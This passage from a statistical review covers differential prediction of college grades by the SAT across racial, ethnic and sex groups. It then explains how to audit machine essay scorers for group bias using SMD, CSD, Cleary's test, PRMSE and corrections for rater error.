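| Hispanic minus White | 264 | −0.10 | 41% | 29% |

These are gaps between students with the same SAT scores and high school grades, measured at the average of each predictor. The Black–White gap is about as large as the predicted difference in college grades between two White students whose high school averages are 0.4 points apart. A gap of that size is hard to call minimal, even though it adds little to the explained variance.

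Results varied widely between cohorts. At one college in 2006, the lines for Black and White students were almost identical. At another in 2007, the Black students' line was half a grade point below the White students' line at the average mathematics score, and the gap widened as scores rose. Aguinis and colleagues concluded that differential prediction does not generalize, and criticized Mattern and Patterson's summary for hiding these differences in an average.

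The comparison exaggerates how much the gap varies, because known artifacts account for more than two thirds of the variation. With chance variation removed, Aguinis and colleagues estimate that the Black–White gap has a standard deviation of about 0.09 across cohorts. If the gaps are normally distributed around the average of −0.19, about 95% lie between −0.37 and −0.01, and about 2% favor Black students. For the Hispanic–White gap, which has a standard deviation of 0.07, about 8% would favor Hispanic students. For typical students, a college can expect its own gap to have the same sign as the national average, but not necessarily the same size.

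The causes of the remaining variation are unknown. Aguinis and colleagues suggest that it may come from differences between colleges in mentoring, course difficulty, grading leniency and stereotype threat (the pressure people feel when they risk confirming a negative stereotype about their group). The published tables have no data on these factors, so the suggestions remain untested.

### The dispute over slopes

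The argument between Aguinis's group and researchers associated with Paul Sackett began with employment tests. In 2010, Aguinis and colleagues challenged the accepted view that slopes rarely differ between groups and that intercept differences usually favor minority applicants. They simulated almost 16 billion samples, varying group sizes, test reliability, range restriction and true bias. The usual regression analysis tended to miss slope differences they had built into the data. It also tended to find intercept differences that they had not built in and that favored the minority group, partly because random error in test scores makes the lower-scoring group look overpredicted.

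Aguinis and colleagues gave as an example of low power a 1999 study of job performance, in which Rotundo and Sackett found no slope difference between 17,020 White and 1,212 Black workers. They calculated that a study with those samples and measures had only a 10% chance of detecting the difference in question. An 80% chance would have required about 90,000 White and 32,000 Black workers and much more reliable performance ratings.

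Mattern and Patterson wrote their SAT study as a reply, but the average cohort contained only about 120 Black or 135 Hispanic students, so most single cohorts also had little statistical power. Combining the cohorts increases power. In the 2016 analysis, the average difference between Black and White students' slopes on each of the three SAT sections was at most about 0.01 grade points per 100 test points. The differences between Hispanic and White students' slopes were similarly small.

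The slope for high school grades did differ between White and Black students. Each additional point of high school average was associated with 0.46 more college grade points for White students and 0.32 for Black students. A common equation therefore overpredicts Black students' college grades most when their high school grades are high. The gap is about −0.26 grade points when high school grades are half a point above the average, and about −0.12 when they are half a point below. The reading and mathematics slopes were somewhat steeper for women than for men.

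Slope differences can also average near zero because they run in opposite directions in different cohorts. For the SAT sections, the Black–White slope difference had an estimated standard deviation across cohorts of 0.07 to 0.09 grade points per 100 test points. This is large compared with the average effect of 100 points in reading or mathematics, which is about 0.04 after controlling for the other predictors. So the test may well have different slopes for different groups at individual colleges, and Aguinis and colleagues were right that small studies could not rule this out. Removing random error with two-stage estimates shrank the average gaps on the SAT by only about a tenth, so their other suggestion, that the intercept differences might be spurious, explains little of the overprediction.

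Dahlke and Sackett returned to the College Board data in *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors*. They combined test scores and high school grades into a single predictor and measured the gap with *d*Mod. They found small overprediction for Black and Hispanic students on average and concluded that the long-observed trends by race and ethnicity do generalize. Dahlke had already written in 2019 that these analyses refuted the findings of Aguinis and colleagues. (Sackett has been a consultant to the College Board.)

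The two sides use "generalize" in partly different senses. Aguinis and colleagues mean that the gap is about the same size everywhere, while Dahlke and Sackett emphasize that the pattern recurs. An average gap of −0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.09 fits both descriptions. These figures are evidence against the idea that underprediction of Black students is common, at least for students near the average.

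### A result that is too uniform

Aguinis and Culpepper reanalyzed the same cohorts in 2024 with a combined predictor that gave equal weight to high school grades and each SAT section. They compared the three regression models by AIC. In all 247 Black–White cohorts and all 264 Hispanic–White cohorts, the model with both intercept and slope differences had the lowest AIC, and the model with no group differences had the highest. Aguinis and Culpepper took these results as evidence of both kinds of predictive bias.

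Such a uniform result would be surprising even if slope differences were large everywhere. The largest slope difference in Aguinis and Culpepper's simulation was 0.278, more than half of the reference group's slope of 0.5. If the true difference were that large in a cohort of average size, with about 1,350 students of whom 120 are Black, the model with separate slopes would have a lower AIC than the parallel-lines model only about 93% of the time, because of chance variation. The probability of it having the lower AIC in all of 247 such cohorts is less than one in ten million.

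The actual cohorts differed in size, and some may have had as few as 15 students in the smaller, focal group. At that size, AIC would choose separate slopes less than 40% of the time given the same large slope difference, and about 16% of the time if the slopes were exactly equal. AIC should therefore have chosen parallel lines for some of the 247 cohorts by chance alone.

The 2016 analysis makes the result harder to explain. The slope difference for each SAT section was significant in only 13% to 19% of the Black–White and Hispanic–White cohorts, and the differences went in both directions, so some cohorts must have had almost none. More than half of the Hispanic–White cohorts also had no significant intercept gap. The 2016 model tested four predictors separately, which gives it less power than a test of one combined predictor, but this is unlikely to explain why only a minority of cohorts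 had significant differences in one analysis and every cohort did in the other.

The uniform result seems more likely to come from a calculation error, or from how Aguinis and Culpepper reconstructed the models from summary tables, than from substantial slope differences at every college. The tables are public, so other researchers could check this. Until someone does, the result adds little to the 2016 estimates, and it does not show how large the differences are or which group they favor.

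### High schools and race

National studies usually compare students by race without accounting for which high school they attended. Suppose graduates of one high school earn college grades 0.2 points lower than their test scores predict, whatever their race. If most of its students are Black, an analysis that ignores schools will find that the test overpredicts Black students' grades.

Mbekeani and Koretz (2024), in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools*, tested this explanation with students who graduated from New York City public high schools in 2011 and enrolled at the City University of New York. After accounting for school characteristics, they found no differential prediction by race or ethnicity among students from the same high school. Overprediction was associated with the proportion of Black and Hispanic students that a high school sent to the university.

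In these data, Black and White students with the same score from the same school could expect similar grades, so the racial gap appears to reflect differences between high schools rather than race itself. The schools whose graduates earned lower grades than predicted may have prepared them less well for college than their scores suggested, or those graduates may have faced other disadvantages in college. A college that used one equation for everyone would still overpredict Black students' grades, because more of them came from these schools. The study covers one university system in one city, and nobody has shown that high schools explain the national gaps.

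### The digital SAT and the return of required tests

The gaps of 0.15, 0.19 and 0.10 are estimates for a version of the SAT that is no longer given. The students, who entered college between 2006 and 2008, took a test with separate reading, mathematics and writing sections. The College Board has since redesigned it, and in 2024 replaced the paper version in the United States with a shorter digital one.

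Most of the newer research examines validity and does not test differential prediction. Two pilot studies listed on the College Board's *SAT Validity* page found that digital SAT scores predicted college performance as well as paper scores did, including in the subgroups examined. Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2024), in *SAT® Score Relationships with College GPA*, found that scores predicted cumulative grades through the fourth year of college, again in every subgroup.

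Other recent College Board studies cover international students, placement in mathematics courses and the risk of failing them. One tracked SAT scores, high school grades and college grades before and after the pandemic by sex, by first-generation status and for historically less represented students. It found that the trends differed by measure and by group. If test scores and college grades have changed by different amounts across groups, the gaps found in earlier studies may have changed too. As of December 2026, the 2019 study was the only one on the College Board's list whose title mentions differential prediction, and it predates the digital test.

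Some of the research connected with the return of required tests did examine differential prediction, under another name. Friedman, Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) studied Ivy-Plus colleges, which are the Ivy League and a few similarly selective universities. According to a summary by Overdeck, an education foundation, they found no "calibration bias," meaning that students from different backgrounds with the same SAT or ACT scores had similar average academic success. Cleary's rule requires this comparison. According to the same summary, high school grades predicted little at these colleges. Students with high school averages of 4.0 and 3.2 differed by less than 0.1 in first-year grades.

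Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine also helped write the report that Dartmouth relied on when it restored its test requirement in 2024. One of the report's main arguments was that disadvantaged applicants were withholding scores that would have helped them get in. This argument for requiring scores does not depend on whether the groups share a regression line.

The Ivy-Plus result is compatible with the older national averages. Highly selective colleges admit students from a narrow range of scores and choose them partly on qualities that the regression leaves out, so the finding may not hold at less selective colleges. It also compares students by background, and a comparison by race or sex may give a different result, so it does not show that the test has stopped underpredicting women's grades.

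### What the gaps mean for fairness

When one equation is used for all groups, it predicts higher grades on average for Black and Hispanic students than they go on to earn. This overprediction is evidence against the complaint that colleges reject Black and Hispanic applicants because the SAT leads them to expect too little of these students. Dahlke writes that the pattern "does not indicate predictive bias against these groups". Aguinis and colleagues answer that the profession's definition of bias covers errors in either direction, and that American employment law also protects majority applicants. Both statements are correct, so the disagreement is mostly about what "bias" means.

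Harsh grading or poor support in college can hide a bias in the test, so the pattern does not show that the test measures everyone's ability accurately. Stereotype threat, for example, could lower Black students' test scores. By itself, this would make the test underpredict their college grades. The average overprediction suggests that any such effect is smaller than the effects that cause overprediction, or that the same pressure also lowers college grades.

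Overprediction also does not show that admissions are fair under every definition of fairness. A college can overpredict a group's grades and still reject a larger share of that group's potentially successful applicants than of the reference group's, which is unfair under Cole's rule.

The complaint about low expectations has more support for women. Suppose a college uses an equation fitted to its male students, which predicts a grade average of 3.00 for a man and 2.90 for a woman. If women earn 0.15 more than this equation predicts, she can expect to earn 3.05, but the college would rank her below him. An equation fitted to both sexes would reduce this error but not eliminate it. At a college with the same mix of students as the national data, it would underpredict women's grades by about 0.07 and overpredict men's by about 0.08.

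Women may earn higher grades than the SAT predicts because they choose courses with more generous grading, or because they have study habits that earn good grades and that the test was never meant to measure. The gap therefore does not establish that the SAT's questions are unfair to women. If course choice is the cause, part of the gap comes from using college grades as the criterion, and a college that corrected for it would be rewarding course choice. If study habits are the cause, the college is overlooking something that helps students succeed, and it could improve its predictions for both sexes by measuring those habits directly.

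## Applying the test to machine-scored essays

In an audit of an essay scorer, the machine score *M* is the predictor and a human score *H* for the same essay is the criterion. Unlike an SAT score used to predict a grade average, *M* does not forecast a later result, and it is usually on the same scale as *H*, so an auditor can subtract one from the other.

If a developer trained the scoring model on human scores by least squares, the model's errors average zero over the training essays. So if it scores one group too high on average, it must score the rest too low. This balance holds only roughly on new essays. A prompted language model may score every group too low, so an auditor has to separate low scoring that affects everyone from low scoring that affects one group.

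The table lists eight invented essays on a scale of 1 to 7, with scores from one human rater and two machines.

| Essay | Group | Human score | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reference | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Reference | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Reference | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | Reference | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | Focal | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | Focal | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | Focal | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | Focal | 5 | 4 | 5 |

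Machines A and B give the reference essays the same scores, but Machine B scores every focal essay one point higher than Machine A does. The reference essays average 5 from the rater and both machines. The focal essays average 3 from the rater and Machine A, and 4 from Machine B.

### Differences between average scores

The usual check is the standardized mean difference (SMD). For each group,

SMD = (average machine score − average human score) / standard deviation.

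A positive value means that the machine scores the group's essays higher than the human raters do. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) recommended investigating any group whose SMD is more than 0.10 from zero when machine scores complement human scoring in high-stakes tests. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) gives 0.10 and 0.15 as common thresholds but notes that no single threshold suits every test. It also advises auditors to consider confidence intervals, because subgroups are often small.

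The check is still in use for newer automated scoring systems. Casabianca and colleagues recommend it for scoring with generative AI, and the Texas Education Agency lists it among the metrics in its 2024 study.

Auditors divide by different standard deviations when they calculate the SMD. ETS uses either the standard deviation of all the human scores or the square root of the average of the human and machine variances. Others use the standard deviation of only the scores within the group. For Machine B's focal essays, these choices give SMDs of 0.58, 0.69 and 0.82, in that order. For Machine A, the SMD is zero with all three because the averages match.

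The term SMD sometimes refers to a different calculation. The auditor first expresses each set of scores in standard deviations from its own overall average, then subtracts each group's average human score from its average machine score. *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) calls the result the SMD. Madnani and colleagues also introduced RSMTool, an open-source auditing program whose documentation, *Evaluation Metrics*, calls the same result the difference between standardized means. RSMTool adopted this measure in version 7.0 because the older subgroup SMD was very sensitive to score distributions.

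The replacement is also sensitive to them. Its value for the focal essays is −0.13 with Machine A and +0.13 with Machine B. An auditor with a threshold of 0.10 would flag both machines, and would treat Machine B's extra point as no more serious than Machine A's result, where the averages match exactly.

This happens because the human scores contain rater error, which spreads them out. If a machine has no group bias and its scores follow the true scores in a straight line, the difference between standardized means is

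(*μ* / *σ*) × (*r*(*MT*) − *r*(*HT*)),

where *μ* is the group's average true score measured from the overall average, *σ* is the standard deviation of the true scores, and *r*(*MT*) and *r*(*HT*) are the correlations of machine and human scores with true scores. If Machine A's scores are the true scores, this comes to (−1/1.41) × (1 − 0.82) = −0.13. A machine that measures writing more accurately than a single rater will therefore look harsh toward low-scoring groups, and a less accurate one will look lenient.

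### Three measures based on individual errors

Loukina and colleagues proposed three measures that separate different kinds of unfairness. Each comes from the *R*² of a regression:

- Overall score accuracy (OSA) is the *R*² from regressing the squared error (*M* − *H*)² on group.
- Overall score difference (OSD) is the *R*² from regressing the error *M* − *H* on group.
- Conditional score difference (CSD) is the *R*² from regressing *M* − *H* on both *H* and group, minus the *R*² from regressing it on *H* alone.

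A larger value means a larger effect of group membership, so a high "accuracy" figure is a bad result. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) used all three measures to compare essay scorers. It describes OSD as based on the "absolute error", as does RSMTool. But the error has to keep its sign, because otherwise overscoring and underscoring would look the same.

Machine B's errors are 1, −1, 1 and −1 on the reference essays and 2, 0, 2 and 0 on the focal essays. The average error is zero for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. This difference accounts for 2 of the 10 units of squared variation in the errors, so OSD is 0.20. The squared errors average 1 for the reference group and 2 for the focal group, which gives an OSA of 0.11. Both measures are zero for Machine A.

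CSD gives the opposite result. The human score alone explains a third of the variance in Machine A's errors, and the human score and group together explain half, so CSD is 0.17. For Machine B, CSD is zero.

The next table adds Cleary's test, which regresses *H* on *M* and group. It also gives the gap underlying the CSD, in points, because an *R*² does not show which group loses or by how much.

| Measure | Machine A | Machine B |
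|---|---|---|
| SMD for the focal group, using all human scores | 0 | +0.58 |
| Difference between standardized means | −0.13 | +0.13 |
| OSA | 0 | 0.11 |
| OSD | 0 | 0.20 |
| CSD | 0.17 | 0 |
| Focal minus reference machine score, at equal human scores | −1 | 0 |
| Focal minus reference human score, at equal machine scores (Cleary) | 0 | −1 |

Machine A is unbiased by Cleary's rule, while Machine B overpredicts the focal group's human scores by a point. The CSD gives the opposite result, with Machine B fair and Machine A scoring focal writers a point too low.

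An auditor who relied only on average errors could approve a very unfair scorer. Loukina and colleagues showed this using the human scores of speakers of six native languages on a test of spoken English. One simulated scorer ignored the recordings and predicted each score from the speaker's native country and the country where they took the test. Because this scorer gave each group roughly the right average, its OSD was only 0.002, compared with 0.012 for a simulated scorer that correlated 0.97 with the human scores. But its CSD was 0.207, while the more accurate scorer showed no significant conditional difference.

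### The conditional score difference reverses Cleary's regression

The table of essays shows why the last two measures disagree. Among essays with a human score of 3, Machine A gives the reference essay a 4 and the focal essays a 2 and a 4, an average of 3. Among essays with a human score of 5, the reference essays average 5 and the focal essay gets a 4. The focal average is therefore one point lower at each human score. But in both groups, the essays that Machine A scores 4 have human scores of 3 and 5.

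CSD compares essays with equal human scores, whereas Cleary compared people with equal scores on the predictor, which here is the machine score. In machine-learning terms, CSD tests for separation and Cleary's method tests for sufficiency. Loukina and colleagues left out Cleary's comparison "for the sake of simplicity", though they called it another important dimension of fairness.

The reversal matters because human scores contain error. Suppose that a machine recovers every essay's true score exactly, human scores have a reliability of 0.7 within each group, and true scores average 4 in the reference group and 3 in the focal group. As with admissions tests, random error means that the best estimate of an essay's true score is three tenths of the way from its human score to its group's average. Among essays with a human score of 4, the average true score is therefore 4.0 in the reference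 group and 3.7 in the focal group. The machine gives these focal essays an average of 3.7, so it seems to mark them down by 0.3 even though it is unbiased.

If the machine score is the true score, predicting human scores from machine scores, as Cleary's test does, shows no gap between the groups. Each human score is then the machine score plus random error, so human scores average the same in both groups at every machine score.

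Real machines are not this accurate. Suppose that the machine score also contains random error and has a reliability of 0.8 within each group. Among essays with a machine score of 4, the average true score is then 4.0 for the reference group and 3.8 for the focal group, and the average human scores also differ by 0.2. Cleary's test now suggests that the machine is too generous to the focal group, while comparing essays with equal human scores still makes it seem 0.3 too harsh on that group. Both results occur even though the machine scores equally good essays from the two groups in the same way.

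Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, describe a similar conflict for yes-or-no outcomes. In one of their cases, which resembles essay scoring, the outcome shapes the data in the same way in every group, but some groups have the outcome more often. A predictor that uses only the data then satisfies separation, but even the best such predictor need not satisfy sufficiency. A scorer that uses only the text can therefore treat essays of equal quality the same in every group and still fail Cleary's test.

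### Comparing essays with equal true scores

ETS suggests that, because human ratings are unreliable, it may be better to compare essays with equal human true scores than essays with equal human ratings. It refers to tests that Matthew Johnson and Daniel McCaffrey developed for this purpose. The question is whether *b*₂ is zero in

*M* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂*G* + error,

where *T* is the true score, the average that an essay would get over all possible raters, and *G* is 1 for the focal group and 0 for the reference group.

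Nobody observes *T*, but an auditor can estimate how much error the human scores contain if a sample of the essays has two independent ratings. As RSMTool calculates it, the error variance is half the average squared difference between the two ratings. Random rater error inflates the variance of *H* but does not change its covariance with *M* or the groups' average scores. The auditor therefore needs to correct only one quantity:

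*b*₁ = covariance of *M* and *H* / (variance of *H* − error variance),

*b*₂ = (focal average *M* − reference average *M*) − *b*₁ × (focal average *H* − reference average *H*).

The variance and covariance are those within the groups. Statisticians call this errors-in-variables regression. Without the correction, *b*₂ is the gap behind the CSD.

For the eight essays, *H* has a within-group variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with either machine's scores. The next table gives *b*₂ for three possible amounts of rater error.

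| Error variance of the human scores | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.67 | +0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0 | +1.00 |

If a second rater always gave the same score as the first, the human scores would be true scores, so Machine A would be unfair to the focal group and Machine B would be fair. If instead the average squared difference between the two ratings were 2, the error variance would be 1, so Machine A would be fair and Machine B would give focal writers a point too much. With only one rating per essay, an auditor cannot tell which case holds.

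An auditor can also fit a structural equation model, which treats the human and machine scores as measures of one hidden true score. The auditor then tests whether the machine's slope, intercept and error variance are the same in every group, which can reveal a machine that is fair on average but less precise for one group. This method may detect smaller differences than errors-in-variables regression, but it depends more on the scores being roughly normal. *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring* (Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey, 2022) instead combines the human and machine scores into a statistic that contains all the information the two scores give about the true score, and compares groups at equal values of that statistic.

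These methods correct the comparison only if rater errors are random and unrelated to group, so they cannot detect a bias that the raters share with the machine. They also depend on a good estimate of the error variance. In the example, an auditor who estimated it as 0.5 when it was 1 would wrongly conclude that Machine A marks focal essays down by two thirds of a point.

### Scores that shrink toward the average

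A machine that measures writing imperfectly minimizes its squared error by keeping its scores closer to the average than the true scores are. If its scores rise by 0.8 for every point of true score, an essay 2 points above the overall average gets a score only 1.6 above it, and an essay 2 points below gets a score only 1.6 below. The machine therefore scores strong writers too low and weak writers too high, whatever their group.

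This shrinkage raises a low-scoring group's average score, because more of its essays are below the overall average. The group's SMD is therefore positive, which seems to show that the machine favors the group, even though the group's strongest writers lose as much as other strong writers do. Those are the writers an admissions office or scholarship committee is interested in.

The reverse happens to a high-scoring group. Loukina and colleagues simulated a scorer by adding random noise to human scores, without using native language, and the resulting scores correlated 0.83 with the human ones. On a four-point scale, German speakers averaged 3.35 in the human scores and 3.16 in the simulated ones, an SMD of −0.13. Japanese speakers, who had the lowest average, had an SMD of +0.11. When the researchers drew a sample in which every language group had the same distribution of human scores, all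 the differences were below 0.02. They concluded that a developer who found this pattern should improve the scorer's accuracy, especially at the ends of the scale, rather than look for a problem specific to German speakers.

Shrinkage does more harm to strong writers in a low-scoring group when the text reveals the writer's group. A model trained to minimize squared error can then reduce its error by pulling each score toward the average of the writer's group. Suppose that true scores average 0 in the reference group and −1 in the focal group, and the machine pulls each score a fifth of the way to the group's average. A reference essay with a true score of 2 then gets 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, while a focal essay with the same true score gets −1 + 0.8 × 3 = 1.4.

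The strong focal writer now loses 0.6 points, 0.2 of them because of group membership. The machine's average error is zero in both groups, so the SMD and OSD are zero. Cleary's test also shows no gap, because the machine score is the best available prediction for each group. Only comparing essays of equal quality can reveal the loss due to group membership.

Loukina and colleagues built scorers of this kind openly by training a separate model for each native language. The correlation with human scores barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.72. The OSD fell from 0.017 to a nonsignificant value, but the CSD more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.135.

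Developers can undo shrinkage by stretching the machine scores until they have the same standard deviation as the human scores. This can overshoot, because rater error adds to the spread of human scores. If the squared correlation between machine and true scores is 0.8 and the human scores have a reliability of 0.7, the stretched scores rise by √(0.8/0.7), or about 1.07, for every point of true score. Strong writers then gain, and low-scoring groups lose on average. When machine scores must substitute for human ones, ETS recommends the scaling that minimizes squared error, which leaves some shrinkage.

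How much is left depends on the accuracy of the machine. The relevant measure is the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE):

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared difference between machine and true scores) / (variance of true scores).

Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) proposed PRMSE in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* because the usual accuracy measures change with the quality of the human ratings. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), which applies PRMSE to generative AI, points out that it too requires two ratings for some essays. When scores are scaled to minimize squared error, a PRMSE of 0.8 means that they rise by 0.8 points for every true-score point, and a PRMSE of 0.95 leaves very little shrinkage.

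Machine scores can be biased against a small group even when PRMSE is above 0.95, a level that ETS says leaves little opportunity for bias across subgroups. If a machine's scores were 0.3 true-score standard deviations too low for a tenth of the writers, the bias would reduce PRMSE by only about 0.1 × 0.3², or 0.009.

### Rater error and shrinkage in a real scorer

The two effects can explain most of what Loukina and colleagues found for a real automated scorer of spoken English. Relative to Spanish speakers, the scorer seemed to score German speakers too low on average, but too high when human scores were equal. But two raters' scores for the same response correlated only 0.66, so the human scores contained a lot of error.

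The next table compares the reported gaps with those expected from an equally accurate scorer with no language bias. The expected gaps are calculated from the published correlations and score distributions, assuming linear relationships and equal rater error in every group. All gaps are in points relative to Spanish speakers, whose essays received an average score of 2.92 from human raters.

| Native language | Average human score | Overall gap reported | Expected without bias | Gap at equal human scores reported | Expected without bias |
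|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.35 | −0.11 | −0.10 | +0.16 | +0.14 |
| Arabic | 2.74 | +0.06 | +0.04 | Not significant | −0.06 |
| Korean | 2.63 | +0.06 | +0.07 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Chinese | 2.60 | +0.09 | +0.08 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Japanese | 2.29 | Not significant | +0.15 | −0.33 | −0.20 |

Rater error and shrinkage are enough to produce roughly the reported gaps for four of the five languages, but not for Japanese. Both comparisons suggest that the scorer gave Japanese speakers a little over a tenth of a point less than it should have, even though their overall gap was not significant. An auditor who looked only at average errors would have missed this group, the only one with fairly clear evidence of a problem. Looking only at CSD would have led the auditor to suspect bias for or against most of the other groups.

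The calculation is rough because only about 6% of the responses had two ratings, but it shows a limit of the simulations. The researchers built the accurate scorers from the human scores themselves, so rater error could not make the two disagree. CSD worked correctly in the simulations for this reason, which does not apply to a real scorer.

### Why accuracy can differ between groups

Auditors also compare how closely a machine agrees with human raters in each group. Lower agreement for one group may mean that the machine scores that group's writing badly, but it can also come from the distribution of scores. Suppose that human scores equal machine scores plus random error with a variance of 0.5 in both groups. If the machine scores have a variance of 1.0 in one group and 0.4 in the other, quadratic weighted kappa is 0.80 in the first and 0.62 in the second, although the errors are the same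 size.

Squared error avoids this problem, but it can still differ between groups simply because their answers differ in quality. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) found that machines score answers of middling quality less accurately than fully correct or fully incorrect ones. Suppose the average squared error is 0.4 for middling answers and 0.1 for the rest. A group in which 20% of answers are middling would have an average squared error of 0.16, and a group in which 60% are middling would have 0.28. OSA would show a difference even if the machine treated answers of the same quality identically in both groups.

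Pfohl and colleagues argue that even a model that predicts as well as possible for every group will usually perform differently across groups if their data have different distributions. Forcing equal accuracy could make scores worse for the group that is easier to score. They recommend weighting the data to make the groups comparable before measuring accuracy. In an essay audit, this could mean giving more weight to the focal group's high-scoring essays until its score distribution matches the reference group's. But if the auditor matches on a single human score, rater error distorts the comparison just as it distorts CSD, because the two groups' essays with the same human score still differ in average true score.

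Differences between groups that remain after a sound adjustment deserve attention even when the average error is zero. If a machine's scores are less precise for one group, more writers in that group will fall on the wrong side of a pass mark by chance. Auditors seldom look for this. According to *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), studies of subgroups in automated scoring have mostly compared average scores, not how dependable the scores are.

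## Choosing the criterion for an essay scorer

An audit can find only the errors that a machine does not share with the criterion. Suppose a testing program's raters score focal writers' essays 0.2 points lower than equally good essays by reference writers. Machine A was trained on these raters' scores and subtracts the same 0.2 points, while Machine B subtracts nothing. Both machines otherwise score every essay perfectly.

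Machine A's average scores match the raters' in each group, so its SMD is zero. Cleary's test and the comparison at equal true scores also show no gap, because an essay's true score is its average over all possible raters and so includes the 0.2-point penalty. Machine B gives focal writers 0.2 points more than the raters do, so an auditor would report that it favors them. If the program then adjusted Machine B to match the raters, it would add their bias to the machine's scores.

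No statistic calculated only from these machine and human scores can solve the problem. An auditor needs evidence from elsewhere, and every available criterion has weaknesses.

| Criterion | What it can reveal | What it hides or confuses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human rating | Errors that the machine does not share with the raters | Bias common to the raters; random rater error distorts some comparisons | Often none, because the program already has it |
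| Average of two ratings | The same errors, more precisely, and how far raters disagree | Bias common to the raters | A second reading of each essay |
| Expert rescoring | Habits of ordinary raters that experts avoid | Bias that the experts share | Slow and expensive, so samples are small |
| Other parts of the test | Bias that raters and machine share | Real differences between skills can look like bias | Little, because students have already taken them |
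| Later writing or course grades | Whether the score predicts later performance equally well for each group | Flaws in the later grading; effects of an unreliable essay score | Years of waiting and lost records |

### Rater error and rater bias

Rater error is random variation in ratings, such as when one rater scores an essay too high because they happen to be lenient or another scores it too low because they are tired. Rater bias is a consistent tendency to favor or disfavor a group. Averaging more ratings reduces the error but does not remove any bias that the raters share.

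In an earlier example, an unbiased machine seemed 0.3 points too harsh on the focal group because the human ratings had a reliability of 0.7. The next table shows how averaging more ratings shrinks this false gap. The last column covers the case where every rater also applies the 0.2-point penalty.

| Ratings averaged | Reliability | False gap from rater error | Penalty left in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
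| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

High agreement between raters is no evidence that they are unbiased, because raters who all make the same error still agree. ETS explains that if a program assigns raters to essays at random, differences between two raters can be related to the writers' characteristics only by chance.

A bias that only some raters have does show in the ratings, because it makes raters disagree more about focal essays. Suppose a quarter of the raters take 0.8 points off focal essays and the others take off nothing. The average penalty is still 0.2, but if the error variance is 0.30 for reference essays, it will be 0.42 for focal essays. A testing program that records who rated each essay can identify the raters who differ from their colleagues, although it cannot tell from the ratings alone which of them are right.

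### Estimating PRMSE from a double-scored subset

An auditor can also use a subset of essays with two independent ratings to estimate the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which measures how accurately a machine predicts true scores.

Suppose the squared difference between the two ratings averages 0.60 in the subset. Half of this, 0.30, is the error variance of a single rating. If single ratings have a variance of 1.00, true scores have a variance of 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70. If the squared difference between machine and human scores averages 0.37, the squared difference between machine and true scores averages 0.37 − 0.30 = 0.07. PRMSE is therefore 1 − 0.07/0.70 = 0.90. The calculation must use essays that the developer did not use for training, because a machine's scores can partly reproduce the rater errors in its training essays.

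In *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023), only 568 of 11,532 students who took an English proficiency test had second human ratings. On one writing question, the two human ratings correlated at 0.823, and the machine's PRMSE was 0.986.

The estimate can be very imprecise if the double-scored subset is small. With 200 double-scored essays and normally distributed errors, the error variance of 0.30 has a standard error of 0.03. The PRMSE would be 0.83 if the variance estimate were two standard errors too low and 0.98 if it were two standard errors too high. With 568 essays, the corresponding range is about 0.86 to 0.95.

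Casabianca and colleagues also split PRMSE into three parts:

PRMSE = *ρ*² − *δ*² − *ρ*²(1 − *γ*)².

*ρ* is the correlation between machine and true scores, and *δ* is the difference between their means, measured in standard deviations of the true scores. *γ* is the ratio of the machine scores' standard deviation to *ρ* times the true scores' standard deviation. A developer can eliminate the last two terms by shifting and rescaling the machine scores, but raising *ρ* takes a better model.

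A biased machine can even have the higher PRMSE. Machine A has a PRMSE of 1 despite its penalty, because it matches the raters' average scores exactly. If focal writers make up a tenth of the sample and the true scores again have a variance of 0.70, Machine B has a PRMSE of 0.994.

### How rater bias reaches a machine

ETS warns that algorithms trained to predict human ratings will reflect the raters' biases, citing *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality* (Wind, Wolfe and colleagues, 2018). How much of a bias an algorithm learns depends partly on what the raters are reacting to. If they mark down features of the text itself, such as dialect features, the algorithm can learn the whole penalty.

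Suppose raters score focal writers 0.2 points lower than equally good reference writers because of something outside the text, such as the writer's name. A model trained on their scores can learn this penalty only as far as the text reveals the writer's group. If it is trained by least squares, it will tend to subtract 0.2 times the probability, given the text, that the writer belongs to the focal group. If the text explains half the variance in group membership among equally good essays, focal writers lose 0.1 points more on average than reference writers. The model is then less biased than the raters, but an audit against their scores would show it favoring the focal group by 0.1 points. The model would also penalize reference writers who write like the focal group.

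To test whether students who use a dialect receive lower scores for it, researchers need a way to measure the dialect in their writing. WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans* describes a 2023 study in which Nesbitt and colleagues built an index of features of African American English in student writing. A lower score may still follow the rubric if the rubric requires standard written English, and the dispute is then about the rubric.

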